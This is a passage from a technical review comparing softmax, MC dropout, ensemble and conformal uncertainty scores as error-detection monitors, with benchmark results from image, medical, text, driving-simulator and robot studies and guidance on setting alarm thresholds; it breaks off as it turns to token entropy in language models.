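| Transformer, CIFAR-100, unseen varieties | 79.9% → 76.7% | 81.8% → 83.2% | 70.0 → 76.3 |
| Transformer, CAMELYON, familiar | 99.6% → 99.6% | 98.1% → 98.9% | 0.09 → 0.05 |
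| Transformer, CAMELYON, new hospital | 83.4% → 60.5% | 78.6% → 64.4% | 62.5 → 304 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging reduced the convolutional network's AURC by about an eighth. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points while AUROC barely changed, so nearly all of the benefit came from the classifier making fewer mistakes. Both versions used dropout in training, so averaging is the likely cause of the gain.

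Averaging helped the convolutional networks fairly consistently, lowering their AURC on all six familiar test sets and on five of the six sets that showed known classes under changed conditions. The exception was the new hospital, where AURC rose from 143 to 151. CAMELYON results vary so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten convolutional networks there instead of the usual five, so this small difference may be noise.

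For the transformers, by contrast, averaging lowered AURC on five of the six familiar test sets but raised it on all six sets with changed conditions. At the new hospital, AURC rose almost fivefold and accuracy dropped to 60.5% on a task with only two classes.

This can't all be attributed to averaging, because Jaeger and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method, using familiar validation data. For CAMELYON, the single-pass transformer was trained without dropout at a learning rate of 0.001, while the averaged one was trained with dropout at a learning rate of 0.003. The two networks therefore had different weights before any averaging, and either the dropout or the higher learning rate could have made the second one less robust.

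The CIFAR-100 row is a cleaner comparison, because both versions used dropout and the same learning rate. The averaged score ranked errors better there, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points and AURC got worse. Judged by AUROC alone, this result would look like an improvement, even though more errors would get past the monitor.

The CAMELYON results also show how a sensible way to choose a model can go wrong. The averaged transformer had the lower AURC on familiar slides (0.05 against 0.09), so a hospital that compared the two versions only on such slides would have chosen the one that failed badly elsewhere. With AURCs this close to zero, there are hardly any errors to compare, and performance at the new hospital matters far more to the choice.

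### What counts as a softmax baseline

The best-known conclusion of Jaeger and colleagues is that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their softmax baselines include the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of one pass and the MSP of the average over 50 dropout passes. By Gal and Ghahramani's argument, the averaged version is itself a Bayesian approximation, and it usually did better than the single pass on the convolutional networks. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate scores than against Bayesian averaging.

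ConfidNet, an elaborate score, uses a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 88.9%, against 87.5% for averaged MSP. But averaging also raised the classifier's accuracy to 75.5%, from 73.3% for the network that ConfidNet monitored, so averaged MSP had the lower AURC (67.0 against 72.7). ConfidNet's inventors had reported that it was superior on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measured by AUROC for errors. On the wildlife photographs, which they had not tested, its AURC was 143, against 62.3 for plain MSP.

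Mutual information can be compared with averaged MSP even more directly, because both scores use the same 50 passes. The predictions and their accuracy are the same, and only the ranking differs. Mutual information did worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the convolutional network's AURC was 88.2, against 81.4 with averaged MSP. It also did worse on animals that were not in the training data (218 against 180), where disagreement between the passes should be most informative.

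Methods designed for OOD detection did well on that task. With a transformer trained on house numbers, for example, the Mahalanobis score, which uses distances between features, had a better AURC than single-pass MSP on held-out digits (124 against 147). But its AURC was worse than MSP's on unseen varieties of the BREEDS categories (159 against 105) and on familiar wildlife photographs (188 against 86.1). A system that encounters many more changed versions of known classes than new classes would do worse with the Mahalanobis score than with MSP.

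### Error detection in medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical datasets. Three contain tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs, and three contain higher-resolution breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The scores included plain softmax confidence, MC dropout with 10 passes, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG and ensembles of three networks. They also included ConfidNet and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest training image of any other class.

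No score beat softmax confidence consistently across the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the test with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that took the most work to retrain, and reached the same conclusion. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes overlapped more in the network's features on those two datasets, which probably explains why distances between features were less informative.

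Ensembles did improve the classifiers:

| Dataset | Measure | One network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | Accuracy | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Colon tissue | Accuracy | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells | Accuracy | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | Accuracy | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC for the diagnosis | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Retinal photographs | AUROC for the diagnosis | 89.9% | 91.8% |

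Bernhardt and colleagues reject AURC for comparing scores because of these gains. On the kidney cells, a score that ordered the predictions at random would have an AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.337 with one network and 0.318 with the ensemble. The ensemble would therefore look better on AURC even if both systems' scores were random.

Jaeger and colleagues require AURC for the opposite reason, since the accuracy gain also prevents undetected errors. The two groups disagree about the measure, but both found that averaging tends to make a classifier more accurate on familiar images and adds little to the ranking. A hospital that is free to replace its classifier should count the accuracy gain, but one that must keep an approved classifier and wants only a better alarm cannot use that gain. The medical results give the latter little reason to add an ensemble.

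Softmax confidence did best in this comparison but was still not good enough to rely on. Every score had an AUROC above 75% on every dataset, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that on most datasets the share of missed errors was still very high when 20% of correct predictions were also flagged. By a rough calculation, even an AUROC of 80% means missing about 36% of errors at that false alarm rate, if the scores of correct and incorrect predictions follow two bell curves of equal width.

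The study concentrates on familiar data, where most errors occur in many deployments, although its colon test images came from different clinics than its training images. Band and colleagues looked at larger shifts on retinal scans. In one test, they used a network trained on American scans to diagnose Indian ones, and in the other, they tested a network on more severe disease than any in its training data. They measured how much the diagnoses improved as the system referred more of its uncertain cases to a specialist. No single Bayesian method performed best throughout, so their results don't support a default method for hospitals either.

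### Calibration as the shift grows

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested how uncertainty estimates change as inputs move further from the training data. In some tests, they corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost its advantage on strongly corrupted ones. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, even with only a few members.

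The study by Ovadia and colleagues is the strongest evidence for ensembles in the older literature. It fits the CIFAR-10 experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, in which an ensemble was six points more accurate than a single network on corrupted images. It is less direct evidence about alarms, because it relied largely on calibration error and on proper scoring rules, such as the log-likelihood, which reward accurate and well-calibrated probabilities as well as how well the scores rank inputs. Jaeger and colleagues object that such measures mix two purposes and can't assess scores that aren't probabilities. A doctor who reads a displayed "95%" on a blurred scan should therefore prefer the ensemble, but a monitor with a tuned threshold needs a separate test of the ranking.

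Smaller studies from the same period support the claim about calibration, with exceptions. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared three ordinary image networks with MC dropout and SWAG versions of each on three datasets. The Bayesian version had the lower calibration error in 15 of the 18 comparisons. All three exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where SWAG raised one network's error from 3.1% to 4.9%. A third Bayesian method, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, had errors of 14% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on the house-number dataset. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which requires only one pass for each prediction.

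### Softmax and MC dropout on text

In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) asked whether MC dropout is worth its computation on text. Their five datasets cover news topics, the sentiment of product and film reviews, and whether a Wikipedia passage needs a citation. They trained a small convolutional classifier on word representations from either the language model BERT or the older GloVe method.

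To reduce the computation MC dropout needs, they applied dropout only at the final dropout layer. The program could then compute the earlier layers once, save the result and rerun only the end of the network 50 times. They combined the 50 outputs in two ways. The first averaged the softmax probabilities. The second counted each pass's predicted class as a vote and took the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all 50 agree.

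They then removed the most uncertain predictions and measured performance on the rest, much as a monitor might refer uncertain cases to a person. The table gives macro F1 for BERT on news articles. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false positives for each topic, then averages over the topics.

| Share of articles removed | Softmax, one pass | Average of 50 passes | Entropy of 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
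| 0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| 40% | 97.4% | 94.9% | 97.0% |

The single pass performed best of the three at every level of removal. With the GloVe representations, it nearly tied with the votes. On the other datasets, too, the better of the two usually led only slightly. The calibration errors of softmax and MC dropout differed by less than one percentage point on each of the five datasets.

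The difference in running time was much larger. On the news articles, the forward passes took 1.09 seconds with MC dropout and 0.013 with softmax. On the product reviews, the largest dataset, they took 4.9 and 0.41 seconds. Holm and colleagues estimate that MC dropout takes at least ten times as long as softmax overall, even with the saved representations. Counting votes added 12 to 216 seconds on the datasets with the clearest timings, although a more efficient program could presumably reduce that.

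When Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT representations, softmax became far more overconfident than MC dropout. They suggest using softmax when the classifier is accurate and computation is scarce, and considering MC dropout when accuracy is likely to be low or mistakes are serious, as in health care. The noise test measured calibration, not ranking, so it supports this advice more for displaying probabilities than for raising alarms. It also doesn't show how full MC dropout, which applies dropout throughout the network, would compare.

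### One larger network instead of an ensemble

A team with enough computation to run an ensemble of five networks could use it to run one larger network instead. Taiga Abe and colleagues compared these options for image classifiers in 2022 and found that a single larger network could match the ensemble in accuracy, quality of uncertainty estimates and robustness to shifted data. Disagreement between the ensemble's members did not explain its better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. Disagreement was high mostly on inputs where a larger single network would also improve.

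If that is right, an ensemble does better on shifted data mainly because it is a better classifier. Jaeger and colleagues' results also suggest this. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, averaging over dropout lowered the convolutional network's AURC from 289 to 269. Replacing the network with a transformer and using a single pass lowered it to 69.0. Across the benchmark, the transformer's gains came from higher accuracy, and it ranked errors about as well as the convolutional network did.

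The transformer was also pretrained on ImageNet, which complicates the comparison. On familiar wildlife photographs it did worse than the convolutional network (86.1 against 62.3), so a larger network is not always better. Ensembles also have practical advantages, because their members can run on separate processors and a team can add members to an existing design without searching for new training settings. But a benchmark that compares an ensemble of five only with one of its members gives the ensemble five times the computation. A fair test should include the best single network possible with the same amount of computation.

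A single network can also provide scores other than softmax entropy. The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues usually matched an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, using only one forward pass.

### Training on a few thousand images or fewer

Bayesian scores have a clear advantage in some tests with small training sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares Bayesian and ordinary networks trained on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits, and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The Bayesian networks used variational inference, with 500 samples for each prediction. For CIFAR-10, both kinds of network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian prior was centred on those weights.

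The table gives AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images for each training dataset. The score in the last column again uses the ordinary network, with no Bayesian averaging, and measures how far an image's logits lie from those of nearby training images.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Softmax entropy | Predictive entropy | Nearest-neighbour distance |
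|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST | 84.2% / 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 MNIST | 88.3% / 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 MNIST | 97.0% / 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10, pretrained | 86.1% / 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

With 500 digits, softmax entropy was slightly worse than chance. Its AUROC was 14.5% for characters from other alphabets, so the network was usually more confident about those than about real digits. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 99.1% on the same test. With 1,000 digits, the average gain from the Bayesian network was 18.5 points, far more than in any error-detection test above.

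Higher accuracy explains only some of this gain. With 5,000 digits, the two networks differed by less than one point in accuracy, yet predictive entropy was still 16 points ahead. Raina and Schmah tuned the Bayesian network's prior and kept the weights that did best on validation data during training. They also reduced the penalty for moving away from the prior to a tenth of its usual strength, a departure from the standard Bayesian objective like those in the previous section. A more carefully regularised ordinary network might close part of the gap. Pearce and colleagues reached an average of 96.3% with softmax entropy on MNIST, using the whole training set, a larger network and different unfamiliar images.

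Much of what a team gains on a small dataset may come from abandoning softmax entropy, whether or not it adopts a Bayesian network. The last column of the table shows that, with 500 digits, measuring distances in the ordinary network worked as well as predictive entropy with 500 sampled networks. With more digits it fell behind, but it still closed most of the gap between softmax entropy and predictive entropy. Combining distances with a Bayesian network worked better still. Nearest-neighbour scores computed from the Bayesian network's averaged logits reached 93.8% with 1,000 digits, in a version that also takes the neighbours' classes into account.

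Pretraining removed almost all of the Bayesian advantage on CIFAR-10, where predictive entropy led softmax entropy by only 0.7 points. Mutual information did far worse than either, at 68.7%. Raina and Schmah attribute the low score to the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, because mutual information nearly matched predictive entropy on MNIST, where they used a more flexible prior. For a team with few images of its own, starting from a pretrained network may therefore matter more than choosing between softmax and Bayesian scores.

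These tests measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar images rather than the classifier's errors, so they don't meet the first condition for a fair comparison. A digit classifier trained on 500 images also misreads many ordinary digits. The tests don't show whether a Bayesian score would find those mistakes better than softmax, and the medical results suggest that the gain could be much smaller than it is for unfamiliar images.

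### Results by setting

Most of these results date from 2019 to 2022. The 2025 study also used old designs, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, and every network in the table below was designed in 2020 or earlier. Extending the results to current classifiers is risky because, in one benchmark, the effect of dropout averaging on changed images reversed between convolutional networks and transformers. A team with a newer network should rerun the comparison on it, using test images from the places where the system will work and the same training for both scores, and report accuracy, AUROC and AURC separately.

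| Setting | Better score | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images, six convolutional networks (Jaeger and colleagues) | MSP averaged over dropout | 0.1 to 1.4 points of AUROC, with lower AURC on all six datasets |
| Errors on corrupted CIFAR-10, convolutional network (Jaeger and colleagues) | MSP averaged over dropout | AURC × 1,000 of 81.4 against 93.0, almost all from higher accuracy |
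| Errors at a new hospital, vision transformer (Jaeger and colleagues) | MSP of a single pass | AURC × 1,000 of 62.5 against 304, with different training settings |
| Errors on six medical datasets (Bernhardt and colleagues) | None consistently better than softmax | No consistent gain in AUROC; ensembles improved the classifiers by 0.2 to 1.9 points |
| News articles, with the most uncertain 40% removed (Holm and colleagues) | Softmax of a single pass | F1 of 97.4%, against 97.0% for dropout votes and 94.9% for averaged dropout |
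| Unfamiliar images, 1,000 MNIST training images (Raina and Schmah) | Predictive entropy | AUROC of 91.8% against 73.3% |
| Unfamiliar images, 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and pretraining (Raina and Schmah) | Predictive entropy | AUROC of 91.2% against 90.5% |

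## Setting the alarm threshold in a running system

The right alarm threshold depends on how common failures are, how much labelled data the team has, and how quickly someone can react. A team can set and check one as follows:

1. Set aside labelled data that played no part in training or in choosing the score. Use one part to set the threshold and keep another for a final check.
2. Choose a limit for the threshold to respect. It can be an error rate among accepted predictions, a share of inputs that reviewers have time for, or a rate of false alarms. Fix the unit too. If a camera takes 30 images a second, a false alarm on 1% of images means one about every three seconds.
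3. Set the threshold. If reviewers can handle 20% of inputs, use the score that 80% of the held-out inputs fall below. For a limit on errors, compute the error rate among accepted predictions at each candidate threshold, and take the highest threshold that stays under the limit with some room to spare.
4. Measure errors and alarms on the final part of the data, and on data from changed conditions, such as another hospital or bad weather.
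5. Decide what happens on an alarm, and test the whole system with that response in place.
6. Once the system is in use, have people label a random sample of accepted predictions. Without this, errors that trigger no alarm may go unnoticed.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, recommend setting the threshold based only on false alarms. A team can measure these on ordinary data, but its recorded failures may not resemble future ones. However, limiting false alarms does not determine how many failures the monitor will catch.

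### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs and fails on 1% of them. A monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good outputs.

| | Failures | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only one alarm in twelve is real, but the monitor still cuts the error rate among accepted outputs from 1% to 0.11%. It is worth using if finding one failure justifies twelve checks and if reviewers stay attentive after a long run of false alarms. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms to 1% of good outputs, or 99 out of 9,900, but the monitor would normally catch fewer failures.

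A larger share of the same monitor's alarms are correct when failures are common. If a new scanner raises the failure rate to 20% and the other two rates stay the same, the monitor produces 1,800 true alarms and 800 false ones. Total alarms also rise from 1,080 to 2,600, so a sudden increase is worth investigating even before anyone checks individual cases.

### How much a small test can establish

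A team might review 300 accepted predictions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, n cases without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

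This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet. Three hundred consecutive images from one drive count as far fewer than 300 independent cases. The team must also fix the threshold before testing it on these cases. If it tries many thresholds on the same 300 cases and reports one that let no failures through, the limit no longer holds.

Tests on physical robots are often much smaller. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for its best monitor on a real robot, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The monitor raised a false alarm on one of eight successful attempts, a rate of 13%. By the same kind of calculation as above, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as 47%.

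### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns softmax probabilities into sets of labels that contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any score that measures how badly a label fits an input, the simplest being 1 minus the label's softmax probability.

1. Take n held-out examples and compute the score of the correct label for each.
2. Choose the share α of inputs for which the set may miss the correct label. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
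3. For a new input X, form the set C(X) of all labels with a score of at most q.

The set then contains the correct label Y with a probability of at least 1 − α:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 examples and α = 10%, for instance, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For the softmax output (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the set contains the first two labels. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one label.

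The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the k lowest is at least k/(n + 1). This holds even if the softmax probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger sets. The guarantee does not apply to images from a new hospital, because they are not exchangeable with the old ones.

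Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all inputs. If 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, coverage of 98% on the easy ones and 58% on the hard ones still gives 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among accepted predictions to α. If half the inputs get a single label and all the misses fall in that half, a 90% guarantee allows a 20% error rate on those inputs.

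Ideally, hard inputs would get larger sets. Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that softmax scores alone adapt poorly to difficulty, because a network is often nearly as confident on hard inputs as on easy ones. They multiply each label's score by a factor computed from E(x), the log-sum score of the logits:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta E(x)}\bigr)$$

The positive constant β controls the shape of the factor. They then recompute q from the multiplied scores. This is equivalent to using the original scores with a separate threshold q/G(x) for each input. Familiar inputs tend to have a large E(x), so they get a stricter threshold and a smaller set.

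The table gives average set sizes for a CIFAR-100 classifier with SAPS, one of the softmax-based scores they tested.

| Required coverage | Softmax score alone | With the added factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 labels | 2.9 labels |
| 95% | 7.5 labels | 5.9 labels |
| 97.5% | 15.1 labels | 10.7 labels |
| 99% | 29.8 labels | 22.9 labels |

The correction makes no difference at 90% coverage but a substantial one at higher levels. A set of 23 labels out of 100 is still of little use to someone who needs one answer, and a smaller average set does not show that the system raises alarms on the right inputs.

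A team can use the same ranking argument to limit false alarms in a system that acts over time. It records the highest score in each of n successful runs and uses the k-th smallest of these as the threshold. If future successful runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, at most a share α of them should trigger an alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs. With eight runs, the lowest possible limit is one in nine, or about 11%.

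### Softmax, MC dropout and ensembles as supervisors

Weiss and Tonella call such a monitor a supervisor, and they tested several on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They compared softmax scores from a single network against MC dropout, ensembles of 50 networks, and Flipout, a way of sampling weights in variational inference. They set each threshold on clean validation images and then applied it to clean and corrupted test images.

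To judge the network and the supervisor together, they combine the accuracy A on accepted inputs with the share Δ of inputs accepted. For classifiers, their S₁ score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S_1 = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/\Delta}$$

The next table shows results on corrupted images with a target of 10% false alarms. MC dropout and the ensemble use the MSP of the averaged prediction. Each cell gives the share of inputs accepted, then the accuracy on those inputs.

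| Images | Accuracy of one network, no supervisor | Softmax (MSP) | MC dropout | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 76% | 49%, 96% | 49%, 96% | 46%, 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 82%, 89% | 83%, 90% | 83%, 93% |
| Traffic signs | 78% | 70%, 97% | 65%, 98% | 63%, 99% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 54%, 75% | 52%, 76% | Not tested |

Every supervisor made the accepted predictions more accurate, and the three methods gave similar results. Image quality mattered more than the choice of method. The softmax supervisor accepted 88% of clean digits, close to what its target implied, but only 49% of corrupted ones. These figures imply that it flagged about 38% of the corrupted digits that the network had classified correctly, almost four times the target. A team that plans its reviewers' workload from clean data could therefore have too few reviewers when image quality drops.

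Of the 15 combinations of method and score, ensembles with the variation ratio had the best average rank on S₁, at 2.8. The variation ratio is the share of networks whose top class differs from the combined answer. MSP from a single network averaged 6.2, the MC dropout scores 6.1 to 7.3, and the Flipout scores 12.2 to 13.1. The other ensemble scores averaged 6.1 to 7.6, no clear improvement on softmax.

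The variation ratio is less useful for a safety monitor than its leading rank suggests. On corrupted digits, it accepted 65% of inputs with 91% accuracy, so about 6 of every 100 inputs were errors that got through. Averaged MSP from the same ensemble let through about 2, but its S₁ was lower (0.63 against 0.76) because it accepted fewer inputs and S₁ weights acceptance and accuracy equally. The variation ratio can take only a limited number of values, so its threshold could not match the target exactly, and it also accepted more clean digits. Weiss and Tonella offer a weighted version of S₁ for teams with other priorities.

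The study gives eleven guidelines. It recommends ensembles if there is enough computing power, and MC dropout or softmax otherwise. About 20 samples gave nearly the same accuracy on accepted inputs as larger numbers, except with the variation ratio, which may need more. Raising the dropout rate to create more variety did not help, and very high rates did harm. The study warns against simply replacing a network's ordinary layers with Flipout layers, since its traffic-sign model needed several attempts to train at all. The last guideline is to keep evaluating and adjusting the supervisor while it is in use, which the results on corrupted digits strongly support.

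### Warning time in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether a monitor could predict that a simulated car was about to leave the road. The car's network predicts a steering angle from camera images. Because the output is a number rather than a class, there is no softmax, and the uncertainty score is the variance of the predicted angle across MC dropout passes or ensemble members.

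The thresholds were set using normal driving in sunny weather. A distribution was fitted to the highest uncertainty score from each short time window, then used to find the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. With one-second windows, a 1% rate would mean one false alarm every 100 seconds of normal driving, and a 0.1% rate would mean one about every 17 minutes.

The test included 265 failures, caused by bad weather or by faults deliberately introduced into the network or its training. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor, measures only how unusual the camera images look.

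| Monitor | Recall 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead | Precision 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 98%, 95%, 83% | 39%, 38%, 34% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 97%, 84% | 81%, 81%, 71% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 99%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 89% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94%, 79%, 64% | 67%, 60%, 53% | 12.8 ms |

MC dropout predicted nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false. SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks, with an average recall of 57%, probably because the images themselves were ordinary. The ensemble of five had the most difficulty in moderately bad weather, where it predicted only 70% of failures three seconds ahead. It caught every failure in extreme weather, but with more false alarms (42% precision).

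These figures are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold setting for each method from its results on the test failures, which a team could not do before deployment. Failures were also far more common in the test than on a road. As in the example with 10,000 inputs, precision would drop sharply if nearly all the monitor's inputs came from normal driving.

### Judging a monitor by the hazards it removes

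Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses.

If every classification error is equally harmful, each of these measures is a count divided by the number of inputs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the safety gain is 0.009 (90 failures caught), the residual hazard is 0.001 (10 missed) and the availability cost is 0.099 (990 good outputs rejected). Where some errors are more harmful than others, the team must define safety and useful work for itself, and its definitions can change whether a monitor is judged good or bad.

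Guerin and colleagues used a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians to show that a monitor can look good when measured by the detector's errors but do poorly when measured by accidents. Their monitor checks the contrast of each image and whether detected objects appear too suddenly. It is not an uncertainty score, but the lesson applies to any alarm. Measured by the detector's errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Without the monitor, about 15% of the 53 simulations ended in a collision. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

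Much of that loss occurred because the car was set to stop at the first alarm and stay stopped. A brief slowdown might have caused a much smaller loss. The simulation also favored the monitor by letting the car stop instantly.

False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In a third test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor could reject unsafe candidates. If the monitor rejected all of them, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe candidates, but when Guerin and colleagues scored the final landing sites, they found a safety gain of only 0.108. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with a worse option.

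An uncertainty score can be combined with other checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, place three checks in series for a network that finds runways during landing. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude to test whether it is on a normal approach. The second looks for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges in the image. The network runs only after these two checks, and the third then examines its internal features. Engineers can verify a simple rule about position far more easily than a learned score. But each extra check brings its own false alarms. Four image checks that each reject 1% of ordinary images could together reject up to 4%, so the team should set the false-alarm limit for the whole chain.

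### Failure detection for robots

Recent work applies similar scores to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Some of these models produce movements as tokens, so softmax gives a probability for each token. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) trains a small detector on the model's internal features from successful and failed runs, and compares it with baselines that use these probabilities.

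The AUROCs below measure how well the detectors distinguish failed runs from successful ones in simulation, on unseen tasks. The test uses each run's highest score at any step.

| Score | Actions sampled per step | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 1 | 53.8% | 69.4% |
| Highest token entropy | 1 | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 10 | 65.4% | 74.5% |
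| Trained detector (recurrent version) | 1 | 72.5% | 84.5% |

Token scores were close to chance for OpenVLA and mediocre for π₀-FAST. One likely reason is that a model can assign high probability to each movement while the task is going wrong. In some failed runs, OpenVLA missed the object and still carried out the placing movement. Several movements may also be equally good, which raises entropy without raising the risk of failure. The trained detector did better, but it needs recorded failures. The sampled actions come from one set of weights, so their variance does not test Bayesian averaging.

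Checking whether a robot's successive plans agree can work very well or not at all. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that one such method, STAC, caught 99% of erratic failures in diffusion policies, a family of robot controllers. In Gu and colleagues' tests on unseen tasks, STAC had an AUROC of 85.3% with π₀-FAST but only 47.9% with a related model, π₀. They used 10 sampled actions, whereas STAC's inventors had used 256. Also, a robot that consistently pursues the wrong plan would not look erratic.

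Gu and colleagues set their alarm threshold with a version of conformal prediction, using successful runs on familiar tasks. New tasks may not be exchangeable with these, so the limit on false alarms is not guaranteed for them. Language-model monitors can also miss their risk targets when the task changes. Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with a nominal confidence of 1 − α, which is not the probability that the alarm is correct. With α = 10%, the monitor in the 10,000-input example meets its limit on false alarms, but only 8% of its alarms are correct.

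Run length can also distort whole-run scores, as *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows on a related set of tasks. Successful runs stopped as soon as the robot finished, after a median of 13 planning steps, while failed runs continued to the time limit and had a median of 28. The number of steps alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 100%. A score that accumulates over time, or takes a maximum over more steps, can therefore separate them too without detecting anything useful. One remedy is to compare only runs that are still in progress at the same step, since a monitor has to decide before the run's length is known.

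### Delay and time to react

Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as enough warning to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour. The car travels about 40 metres in that time. The ensemble of five takes 2.5 milliseconds per image, during which the car moves 3 centimetres, and 128 passes of MC dropout take 47 milliseconds, during which it moves 63 centimetres. For this small network, repeated passes use very little of the warning time.

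Repeated passes through the network can still be too slow to keep up with the camera. At 30 images a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so a monitor that needs 47 milliseconds per image would have to skip some. Larger networks leave less time to react. If one pass takes 100 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, 20 passes take two seconds and leave one second of the available three to react.

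For a robot, the delay can also affect normal operation. In Gu and colleagues' timings, sampling ten actions instead of one made π₀ 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower at every step, even when nothing was wrong. Their trained detector added less than a millisecond. A hospital that reads scans over hours or days isn't limited by this delay, so it can choose between softmax and repeated passes based on accuracy and how much computing each needs.

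If computing time is limited, a team could compute softmax entropy for every input and run the Bayesian network's extra passes only when the entropy is high. This saves computation and can remove some false alarms, but it cannot catch failures where the single network is confident.

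## Token entropy and Bayesian adapters in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a softmax distribution over its whole vocabulary. Softmax scores can therefore be computed at every step, as they are for a classifier. But a monitor usually has to assess the whole answer, and a model can word the same answer in many ways, which complicates both softmax scores and Bayesian disagreement. Because language models are so large, Bayesian methods for them usually cover only a small set of added weights.

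### Scoring tokens and whole answers

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, given the question x and the tokens written so far:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For an answer of one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, this works like the softmax entropy of a classifier. For longer answers, a common score is the mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the T tokens that the model actually wrote:

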